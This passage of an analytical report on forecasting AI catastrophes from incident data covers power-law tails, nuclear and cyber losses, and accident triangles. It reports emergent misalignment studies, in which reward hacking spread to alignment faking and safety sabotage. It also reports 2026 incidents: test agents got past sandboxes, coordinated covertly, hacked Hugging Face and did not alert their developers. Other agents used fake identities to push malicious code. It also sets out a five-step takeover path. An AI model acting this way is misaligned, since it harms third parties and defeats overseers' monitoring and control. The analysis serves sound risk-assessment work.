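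An analyst has to estimate the exponent from the recorded events, and a small error in it greatly changes the result when extrapolating over six powers of ten. The standard error of the usual estimate is about the estimated exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With 100 events and an estimate of 0.7, the 95% range is roughly 0.56 to 0.84. In the example, an exponent of 0.56 implies one event with a million deaths every two years, while 0.84 implies one every 110 years. That range assumes the power law is exactly right and nothing is missing from the data.

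A short record can also make the risk look lower than it is when the tail is heavy. With an exponent of 0.7, the deadliest event of the year would kill fewer than about 33,000 people in half of all years. But deaths would average about 3 million a year in the long run, even with the toll of each event capped at the world's population of 8 billion. Most of that average comes from events that a record of a few years would probably not contain.

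Uneven reporting distorts the exponent too, because large events are more likely to be recorded. Suppose the true exponent is 1 and the chance of being recorded doubles with every tenfold increase in deaths, until every event with more than 1,000 deaths is recorded. The recorded events below that size would appear to have an exponent of about 0.7. Extending this curve to a million deaths would overestimate the risk about tenfold. If every event had the same chance of being recorded, even a very low one, the exponent would not change.

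### Reactor losses

Nuclear accident records can be used to test engineers' predictions of how often extreme losses occur. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, examined a database of 99 events since 1952 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. The losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. Losses above $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as engineers had predicted. Safety analyses from the 1970s, which later studies broadly confirmed, had predicted that such losses would be extremely rare.

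A simpler comparison, between predicted and actual accident counts, gives a similar result. Typical safety analyses put the rate of core damage between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The world had accumulated 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so even the highest of these rates implied about one accident. There had been three to five, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident or three. The analyses also implied about 0.1 accidents with a large release of radiation, and there had been two to four. Because these accident counts are small, Sornette and colleagues turned to the larger set of losses.

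They use a simple model to show how such a gap could arise. An accident begins with some initial damage. At every step it either stops or, with probability β, gets worse and multiplies the latest damage by a factor Λ. If Λ is greater than 1, the losses follow a power law for large accidents, with the exponent

**a = |ln β| / ln Λ**

The curve from the safety analyses fits a β of 0.90 and a Λ of 1.05, which gives an exponent of about 2.2. The actual losses fit 0.95 and 1.10, which gives about 0.5, not far from the 0.7 measured directly. Changing each number by about 5% turns a fairly thin tail into a very heavy one, because the errors compound over many steps. For example, an accident has a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 steps if β is 0.90, and a 7.7% chance if it is 0.95.

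As safety improved, the number of nuclear events fell from 3.6 a year between the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to slightly above two a year after Chernobyl, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the relative frequency of large and small losses. The industry had become better at preventing accidents, but apparently no better at limiting their size. A fall in the number of AI incidents might likewise be weak evidence of how bad the worst ones could be.

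The hundredfold gap deserves some caution. The database draws on archives and news reports and covers many kinds of nuclear facility, and Sornette and colleagues call it too unreliable to support policy recommendations. The safety analyses covered one reactor at a time and left out some of the ways an earthquake or flood can affect a whole site. American precursor analysis, which starts from faults that have occurred, has a better record, although it estimates core damage rather than financial loss.

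There is less doubt that a few accidents dominate the losses. In Wheatley and colleagues' larger database, Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage from 174 accidents since 1946. In 2010, the same database would have contained less than half of that damage.

### Cyber losses

Cyber insurers face a problem more like the one with AI, because they see many small losses and few large ones, and the technology keeps changing. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the frequency of the largest cyber losses from smaller ones. It defines a catastrophe as an event that costs at least $1 billion, which is tiny compared with a global catastrophe, and a "kitten" as one that costs less but has more than one victim.

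Henderson and colleagues used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that arose from the same event. This produced more than 150 smaller events ("kittens") and four known catastrophes, including the MOVEit data theft and the CrowdStrike outage. Insurance payments were a poor measure of size because policies have deductibles and upper limits, so they used the number of organisations that made claims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. All four catastrophes were among the ten largest events by this measure, which suggests that it roughly tracks cost.

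The sizes were consistent with a power law with an exponent of about 0.74, so an event ten times as large was about 5.5 times rarer. To see how uncertain the forecasts were, the researchers refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
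| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

They then compared the second row with a separate list of cyber catastrophes. Taking MOVEit's cost as $1 billion, they found nine events at least ten times as large between 1998 and 2026, whereas the curve predicted one. Henderson and colleagues point out that 82% of the losses on that list date from 1998 to 2004. With CrowdStrike's estimated cost of $1.7 billion as the baseline, only one event since 2005 was ten times as large, which fits the prediction well.

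This explanation may be right, but it weakens the forecast. If large cyberattacks were much more common twenty years ago than they are now, they could become common again, and nobody can tell when from a curve fitted to five years of claims. The choice of baseline also matters. An extrapolation over one power of ten was either accurate or wrong by a factor of nine, depending on how one converts victims into dollars. Extrapolating from AI incidents with one death to a catastrophe with a million deaths would mean crossing six powers of ten.

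The claims also don't show that a power law is the right curve. Henderson and colleagues tried two alternatives whose tails eventually become thinner, and both fitted slightly better, though not significantly. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. One of the alternatives multiplies the power law by an exponential cutoff that matters only for very large events. If the cutoff were set at ten times the size of the largest recorded event, events as large as that recorded one would be about 10% less frequent than under the pure power law, which would be hard to detect, but events a hundred times larger would be about 22,000 times rarer.

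There is not yet enough data on AI losses to attempt a comparable fit. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a distribution from a similar technology. For a warehouse that replaces conventional machinery with AI-driven robots, an analyst could start with the known delays of the old machines and add a small probability of an extreme failure, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. This may be useful for planning a warehouse, because the analyst will soon have data on the robots to correct the first guess. For a catastrophe, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the probability and tail the analyst chose to add.

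### Limits and thresholds

Every kind of incident has a maximum severity, and for many AI incidents it is low. A single car crash can't kill a million people, so extending a curve fitted to car crashes out to a million deaths would give a probability for an event that can't happen. A faulty software update that made a million cars crash at once could kill that many, but its frequency would depend on how companies test and distribute updates, and records of ordinary crashes contain little information about that.

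People's reactions can also limit the largest losses. Henderson and colleagues cite the NotPetya cyberattack, when companies that had not yet been infected switched off their computers as the news spread. They argue that their estimates may be too pessimistic because of reactions like this. Estimates for AI accidents that unfold over days could be too pessimistic for the same reason, but probably not estimates for accidents that end before anybody notices them.

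Other catastrophes might be much more likely than the curve suggests, because they begin only when a system crosses a threshold. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes this with a simple mathematical model. Some property of an AI system, such as its training compute or its degree of independence, varies at random. Losses are zero or small until that property exceeds a critical value, when the system jumps to a different state and the loss becomes very large. The probability of a catastrophe is then almost the same as the probability of crossing the threshold, which can't be estimated from the sizes of earlier losses.

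Perrier shows what would follow if AI systems had a threshold, but offers no evidence that they have one and leaves open which property would matter. The main result also assumes that losses become unlimited at the threshold. In Perrier's worked example, losses instead grow with the distance beyond the threshold, so the chance of the worst outcomes also depends on how far a system exceeds it.

A hypothetical AI program that copies itself to other computers shows how a threshold could work. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.9 further copies before somebody deletes it. Every outbreak will eventually die out, after reaching ten computers on average. A record of such outbreaks would contain many small ones and a few larger ones, and an analyst could fit a curve to their sizes. If a more capable version makes 1.1 copies on average, the standard model of such chains gives each outbreak about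 an 18% chance of never dying out by itself. The analyst could not foresee this from the sizes of the old outbreaks alone, but could see the danger approaching by measuring how many new copies each copy made and noticing that the average was nearing 1.

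## Whether minor failures and catastrophes share causes

Small outbreaks of a self-copying program are useful warnings because an unstoppable outbreak would spread in the same way. Most AI incidents have no obvious link to a catastrophe. Voice-cloning scams and biased hiring software do harm, but it isn't clear that twice as many of them would mean a higher chance of human extinction.

Anyone who predicts catastrophes by counting minor failures relies on three premises:

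1. Minor failures have certain causes.
2. A catastrophe would have the same causes, plus conditions that make the outcome worse.
3. The ratio of minor failures to catastrophes is stable.

If all three are true, dividing the number of minor failures by the ratio gives the expected number of catastrophes. Premises 1 and 2 make up the common-cause hypothesis. They are easy to defend for a genuine near miss, but much harder to defend for a collection of events that have little in common except that they involve AI.

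Premise 3 can fail even when minor failures and catastrophes share causes. Wright (2002) points out in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* that a train driver may pass a red signal for the same reasons on an empty line as at a busy junction. Whether the train can hit another one depends on the track layout. Suppose drivers pass 1,000 red signals a year and one of these errors leads to a collision. If the railway then sends more trains through its junctions and doubles the chance that an error ends in a collision, the same 1,000 errors will lead to two collisions a year. Better training would still prevent collisions, because drivers still pass red signals for the same reasons. But an analyst who keeps dividing the number of errors by 1,000 will predict only one collision a year.

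Shared causes are a good reason to prevent minor failures, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe from counts of minor failures also requires a known and stable ratio of minor failures to catastrophes.

### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, the safety engineer who popularized the common-cause hypothesis, estimated in 1931 that out of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw these numbers as a triangle and present the one major injury as a death. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, explains that Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer as major, and only scratches, bruises and other first-aid cases as minor. Most of the injuries at the top of the triangle were therefore not disasters.

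Manuele tried to find Heinrich's original data but could not. The description of the 330 accidents also changed between editions of Heinrich's book. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were only similar, and in the third they were similar and involved the same person. Heinrich kept the same numbers and did not explain the changes. The ratio is also absurd for some accidents, since it implies that a builder who steps backwards into an open shaft on the tenth floor has a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt.

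Later researchers found very different ratios. Wright cites Bird, who analysed 1.75 million accident reports and found 600 incidents without visible damage for every serious injury. Wright also cites Skiba's German figures, which imply about 70,000 near accidents for every death. The ratio also depends on the job. Railway maintenance workers have many near misses and relatively many deaths, but fewer injuries in between, because a train usually either misses a person or kills them.

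The 1980 fifth edition of Heinrich's book warns that the ratio does not mean that frequent and severe accidents have the same causes. Manuele credits this edition to Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, so the warning is probably theirs rather than Heinrich's. The book reports that handling materials caused 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity caused 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any lesser injuries, so a manager who looked only at the most common injuries would overlook electrical hazards.

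Petersen and Roos also report that over about forty years the rate of accidents in the United States fell by 80%, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. They saw this gap as evidence against a common cause. Wright replies that the two rates clearly fell together, which suggests that they are related in some way. Both points are reasonable, but the ratio between the two rates did change. A forecaster who assumed a constant ratio would have expected the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities to fall to 20% of its original level, but it fell only to 33%, which is 65% higher than the forecast.

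Manuele cites insurance data that show a wider gap. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of American workers' compensation claims fell, but the percentage drop for claims above $50,000 was only about a fifth of the drop for claims below $2,000.

### Mines, chemical plants and railways

Yorio and Moore (2018) used much better data in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each reported near miss raised them by 8%.

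Much of this effect came from mine size, because large mines have more accidents of every kind. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of accident, a disabling injury raised the odds of a death by 37% and a near miss raised them by 2%. Injuries that caused missed working days and injuries that needed only medical treatment no longer predicted deaths. Even before the adjustment, injuries that needed only medical treatment predicted deaths better than injuries that caused missed working days, which is the reverse of the order a triangle implies.

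The triangle reappeared when Yorio and Moore measured severity by the total number of working days that a mine lost to injuries or restricted duties. Among mines with the same hours of work, those that lost 1 to 16 days were no more likely to have a death in the next year than those that lost none. Compared with mines that lost none, the odds were 1.75 times as high for mines that lost 17 to 100 days and 2.7 times as high for those that lost more. Whether the pattern appeared therefore depended on the definition of severity, since the mines and years were the same. Yorio and Moore conclude that a mine with fewer minor accidents should have fewer deaths, but that nobody can say how many fewer.

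Near misses predicted deaths when many actual injuries did not, possibly because about three-quarters of the reported near misses were collapses of a roof or rock face, which could easily have killed someone. Mines had to report such events by law, so the near misses in the data were mostly dangerous ones.

Other accident records contain mainly events that could never have become disasters. Wright describes unpublished work by the safety researcher Andrew Hale at a Dutch chemical plant, where nearly all the injuries that kept people off work happened during activities such as walking and using the stairs. The plant's managers would learn very little about the risk of an explosion by counting these injuries. Wright also cites evidence that chemical companies with many such injuries do not tend to have many leaks. Hale's solution is to draw a separate triangle for each type of disaster, with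 only the near misses that could have become that disaster at its base.

Unlike Yorio and Moore, Wright compared the causes of near misses, incidents that only caused damage, and incidents that killed or injured someone, using 240 incidents at one British railway company. Of 21 possible causes, 18 showed no significant difference between the groups. The exceptions were errors of knowledge, poor training and poor procedures, and the last two contributed to injuries more often than to near misses.

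Wright calls this qualified support for the common-cause hypothesis, which seems right. With 240 incidents and 21 causes, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed, and one possible cause appeared in no incident. The sources also differed, with many near misses taken from confidential staff reports and the serious accidents from formal inquiries.

Two later studies also support the hypothesis. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses in which Dutch trains passed red signals. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, found some support in 16 reports of near misses in French aviation, but they did not study accidents and suggest that the same factors may interact differently in them. The best evidence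 for shared causes therefore comes from comparing events of one type, such as passing a red signal, on one kind of system.

### Matching AI failures to catastrophes

AI incidents are much more varied than missed signals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* distinguishes misaligned systems, harmful use by people, organisational failures, and competition to deploy AI, and points out that these need not have the same causes or require the same safeguards. The possible catastrophes differ too. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe an active loss of control, where an AI system undermines human control, and a passive one, where people stop meaningfully supervising AI systems. Either could happen suddenly or over many years.

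Incident databases can't show which failures share causes with which catastrophes. For example, Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents involving children and paired each harm with the main failure in the same incident, but they stress that a pairing shows only that the two occurred together. The matches below are therefore inferences from how each failure happens.

| Failure | Closest catastrophic pathway | Possible shared cause |
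|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | None for loss of control; possibly a forged message during a nuclear crisis | People can't check a convincing fake in time |
| Factual error | An accident in a critical system, or passive loss of control | People rely on answers they don't check |
| Biased decisions | None for the bias itself; passive loss of control for the way people use the system | Officials follow software that nobody can effectively challenge |
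| Harmful companionship | Active loss of control by a system that manipulates people | Training that rewards approval |
| Cheating on tasks | Active loss of control | Training that rewards the appearance of success |
| Agents exceeding their authority | Active loss of control | An agent pursues its task past the limits set for it, and the barriers are weak |

Deepfake fraud is very common in the databases but has one of the weakest links to catastrophe. The cause is usually a criminal who wants money, and the number of cases depends on how many criminals there are and how cheap their tools have become. Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would have a different motive, need different help from an AI system and face different safeguards. A doubling of deepfake scams would therefore give an analyst almost no reason to change an estimate of pandemic risk.

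Fewer recorded factual errors could even mean more danger, because people may come to depend on a system that is rarely wrong and stop checking it. Doctors will read every note from a medical transcription tool that makes a mistake in one note out of ten. If the error rate falls to one in 10,000, many will stop reading the notes, and a dangerous mistake is more likely to reach a patient. Officers could likewise stop checking a military warning system that is almost always right.

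Biased decisions usually come from skewed data or a poor choice of what to measure, and neither could plausibly lead to extinction. But in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials also acted on a biased system's results for years while families struggled to challenge them. That resembles a passive loss of control on a small scale. Such a case can show how people lose control over automated decisions, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen to a whole society.

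Harmful companionship is more closely linked to catastrophe. A chatbot may agree with a user's delusions because its training rewarded answers that people liked. A much more capable system with the same training might learn to manipulate its supervisors, since that would also earn their approval. However, some companion products cause harm while working as intended, because their developers designed them to keep users talking.

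The closest matches are cheating and exceeding authority, because both involve a system that pursues a goal in a way its operator did not want. Even here, similar events can have different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides causes into features of the system, features of its context and errors in the agent's thinking. In its example, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, which tricks the agent into exceeding its authority and sending private information to a stranger. Another agent might send the same information because doing so helped it finish a task. Only the second case has much in common with a misaligned system that takes control by itself.

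Minor failures and catastrophes might share organisational causes. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They identify similar organisational problems before each disaster and argue that AI developers have them too. A company that rushes its testing might well release both a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and an agent that escapes its controls.

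This is the best argument for counting a wide range of minor failures, but it works only for comparing companies. It doesn't apply to the many incidents caused by outsiders, such as fraudsters. Because Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had disasters, their comparison can't show how many other organisations had the same problems without a disaster.

### Does misbehaviour spread?

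Researchers can test the common-cause hypothesis more directly on AI than on railways. They can train a model to misbehave in a minor way and then see whether it also misbehaves in more serious ways. Emergent misalignment occurs when a narrow kind of bad training makes a model misbehave in settings the training did not cover.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's training programme. As expected, the model learned to get rewards without solving the tasks properly. But it also began to do worse things that nobody had trained it to do, pretending to share its developers' goals in 50% of responses on one test and sabotaging safety research in 12% of trials on another. This is strong evidence that a minor failure and a much more serious one can share a cause.

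The same experiment shows how easily the ratio between cheating and broader misalignment can change. MacDiarmid and colleagues broke the link between the two by adding instructions that changed what cheating meant in the context of the training. The model still cheated as often, but it no longer became misaligned more broadly. Someone who counted only the cheating could not have told the more dangerous version of the model from the safer one.

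The size of the effect also depends on the details of the training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found some emergent misalignment outside Anthropic's training environment. A reader noted in a comment on their post that the rates were low on all but one of the tests and that the error bars were fairly wide. Instructing the model to cheat also led to the highest average rate of misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result.

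Good behaviour can also spread from one situation to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models in fictional situations where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

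Yet training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training the model on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. This worked equally well on the original test with about 1/28 as much data, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. Results from a single test can be misleading for released models too. The developers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained it on situations like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone there, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

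If training removes misbehaviour in one setting but not in others, the misbehaviour in those settings probably has at least partly separate causes. Fixing the failures that people notice can then make a count of them less useful for estimating the rest. Suppose a model commits 1,000 minor violations and ten serious ones a year, a ratio of 100 to one. The developer trains it on the minor ones until only 100 a year remain, but the number of serious ones doesn't change. An analyst who still uses the old ratio will expect one serious violation a year instead of ten.

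### Predicting simulated loss of control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict severe failures from smaller tests. They scored 13 AI models on 29 tasks measuring motives that conflict with what people want (such as self-preservation or a desire for power), the ability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they assume an AI system must have all three to escape human control.

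To check the scores, Huang and colleagues built 20 longer scenarios with 20 test cases each. In one scenario, an agent that is short of memory can shut down a competing program and tell its monitor, another AI model, that this was routine maintenance. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the monitor failed to detect it.

When Huang and colleagues compared models on each scenario separately, the correlation between scores and failure rates was 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates. When they averaged each model's results over all the scenarios, the correlation rose to 0.84. Averaging reduces noise, but there were only 13 models, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.54 to 0.95.

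The result is useful evidence that small tests can identify which models will do worst in more serious situations, but weaker evidence about a real loss of control. All the failures were simulated, and Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining behaviours that their scores already measured. In one published example, the agent's instructions told it to keep a hidden copy of some malicious code. An agent that obeyed misbehaved by following orders, which is a different failure from developing a harmful goal on its own.

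Even a perfect correlation would only show which models are more dangerous. If one model failed in 10% of the scenarios and another in 40%, the second would probably be more dangerous in real use, but its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe could be one in ten or one in a billion.

Multiplying the three scores also shows why the ratio of minor to severe failures is unlikely to stay constant as AI improves. Suppose a new model has the same motives as the previous one but scores twice as high on both its ability to cause harm and its ability to evade monitoring. Its overall score would be four times as high, even though it would not try to misbehave more often. In mining, by contrast, roof falls do not become more deadly from one year to the next.

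### Systems that hide their failures

A capable AI system with harmful goals might have few recorded failures before it causes a catastrophe. Suppose one model misbehaves 20 times a year and people catch it half the time, while a more capable model misbehaves 1,000 times a year and people catch it 1% of the time. Each would have ten recorded incidents a year, although the second misbehaves 50 times as often. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to achieve its harmful goals would have no incidents until then, so counting incidents would not distinguish it from a safe system.

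This problem has no close parallel in industry. Workers may hide an accident, but a loose rock can fall whether or not an inspector is present. In their scenarios, Huang and colleagues counted only failures that the monitor had missed. They could find these failures because they had designed the situations and could examine everything the agent did. An incident record based only on that monitor would have included none of them.

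One reply is that AI systems are unlikely to go straight from harmless to hiding their actions perfectly. Earlier models would probably try to deceive people and do it badly, as some already have. Companies also run the same model many times. If a model ran 100 million times a year and gave itself away in one run out of a million, there would be 100 chances a year to notice.

That is a good reason to investigate clumsy deceptions, and it makes a complete absence of warnings less likely. But the number of warnings would still be an unreliable measure of danger. People would have to recognise those 100 cases among millions of ordinary mistakes. Developers would then train the model to stop the behaviour they had found, and the number of incidents would fall whether this removed the model's harmful goals or only its clumsy ways of pursuing them. Kutasov and colleagues similarly warn that training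 directly on a test can make misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it elsewhere.

Serious problems can escape notice even without deliberate concealment. After investigating security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted scope.

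## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 as near misses

Two of the best-documented cases of AI agents exceeding their authority happened in July 2026. The agents were supposed to solve hacking exercises but targeted real organisations and people instead. A reactor analyst would ask how far each sequence of events went, what stopped it, and what else would have had to happen to cause a catastrophe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

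OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other.

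Some of the exercises were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw they involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible exercises. METR evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

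Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any exercise, so they did not need the attack to find the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained the code. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

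According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 worker programs in Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models or software.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it because others were. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

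### What stopped it

The attack followed two months of smaller events. On 8 May, an agent in training could not open the files it needed for its task. It tried to reach the internet and failed, but left a file on the shared service. Within a week, other agents were using such files to exchange messages. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue.

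The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and tightened its controls. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. A reactor analyst would have treated each of these events as a precursor. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

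| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| No internet access | Agents got past it |
| Separation between agents | Agents got past it |
| The agents' own restraint | Of 533 agents already on the board, over 90% joined the attack |
| OpenAI's early alerts | Worked, but the tests continued |
| Hugging Face's monitoring | Detected the attack; Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| OpenAI's later alert | Worked on 19 July, six days after the attack ended |
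| Shutting down the models | Worked, between 20 and 25 July |
| Product safeguards | Switched off for the test |

Hugging Face's monitoring deserves much of the credit. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a system based on language models picked out the attack from routine security data. But the attack was already fading by then. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified, had ended around the start of 12 July, and METR does not know why. An analyst can't count an unexplained ending as a safeguard, because it might not happen next time.

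On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to gain administrator access to OpenAI's internal service again. Activity inside OpenAI's own systems that day set off the alert that eventually led the company to discover its part in the attack.

To calculate q for this event, an analyst would need the failure rate of each barrier that worked. Thousands of tests at other plants provide that rate for the diesel generators in Iowa, but no comparable figure exists for how often a company's monitoring misses an attack by hundreds of AI agents.

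### A near miss for what?

The answer to whether the attack was a near miss depends on the harm in question.

| Outcome | Status | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in at another company | Happened | Nothing |
| Serious damage to Hugging Face or its users | Near miss | An agent that used its access to destroy or alter something important |
| Agents that keep running after people try to stop them | Precursor | Computers outside OpenAI's control, or a way to stay hidden inside it |
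| A global catastrophe | Early precursor at most | All of the above, plus the means and a reason to do harm on that scale |

Hugging Face may have only narrowly avoided damage. Axios describes an agent that chose not to delete or reboot parts of the company's infrastructure because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access. Another agent, quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. But 700 agents were involved, so the outcome depended on the least restrained of them.

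The distance to a catastrophe was much greater. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as the agents at OpenAI did, and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The agents still ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company could turn them off once it understood what was happening.

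One of the METR investigators nevertheless thinks the incident went a long way. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. This is a judgment about how severe the behaviour was, and does not mean that a takeover had a 50% chance of following. Cotra describes a path that would still have needed roughly five more steps:

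1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.
2. They disable or corrupt the systems that could detect it.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group.
4. They gain control of the company and its AI development.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on these systems, which allows the agents to seize power.

If each step had a 50% chance of following the one before, the chance of completing all five would be about 3%. At 10% each, it would be one in 100,000, about 3,000 times lower. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, but there are no records from which to calculate a frequency for any of the five. Hellman's estimates for nuclear war had the same weakness, although only two of their steps lacked such records.

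METR's investigation could not narrow the range because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the most relevant question, which was whether the agents would have done more serious harm in different circumstances.

### The UK test incident

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. Willison (2026) quotes its technical report, which covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that these occurred in 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

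*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how agents tried, among other things, to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. They also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had to approve the code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

The barriers differed from those at OpenAI. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The agents therefore had no network barrier to get past. Out-Law adds that AISI had not explicitly told them what not to do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agents to wrongly believe that their challenge had no solution.

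The remaining safeguards were the resistance of the targets and AISI's monitoring. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, declared an incident and ended the tests. If the malicious code had gone into the project, it might have reached everyone who installed the software. That would have been a serious cyberattack, but far short of a global catastrophe.

For this incident, unlike most, the total number of runs is known. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. The figure applies to models without their usual safeguards, on two challenges, some with misleading instructions, so it is not a reliable estimate for agents that book flights or write code for customers.

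The count again depends on the unit. The AI Incident Database lists this case as one incident, but an analyst could just as reasonably count 10 runs or 19 actions. The Hugging Face case could be counted as one incident, 700 agents, or more than 17,000 logged events.

### Attempts and openings

Agents at AISI had an open route to the internet, while those at OpenAI had to find one. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, proposes a model that keeps this difference visible. It treats an agent's run as a series of attempts. At each attempt the agent may finish the task properly, stop safely (by giving up or asking a person for help), or cause an effect outside its authorised scope. If none of these happens, it tries again until it reaches a limit. The chance of an out-of-scope effect at any attempt is

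**e = a × b**

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. If a is 5% and b is 20%, then e is 1%, the same as if a is 1% and b is 100%. In the first case the agent makes five times as many attempts, but the sandbox blocks four out of five.

In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. The attempt rate, a, was therefore 92%, and the share of attempts that succeeded, b, was 13%. A researcher who recorded only the successes would have reported a rate of 12% and missed the 20 failed attempts.

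The split doesn't fully separate the agent's effect from the sandbox's. An agent may try more often when it sees a weakness in the sandbox, and a more capable agent may choose attempts that are more likely to work, which raises b even if the sandbox stays the same.

The model also shows the value of an agent giving up. If a task is impossible and each attempt has a 1% chance of an out-of-scope effect, further attempts add risk with no chance of success.

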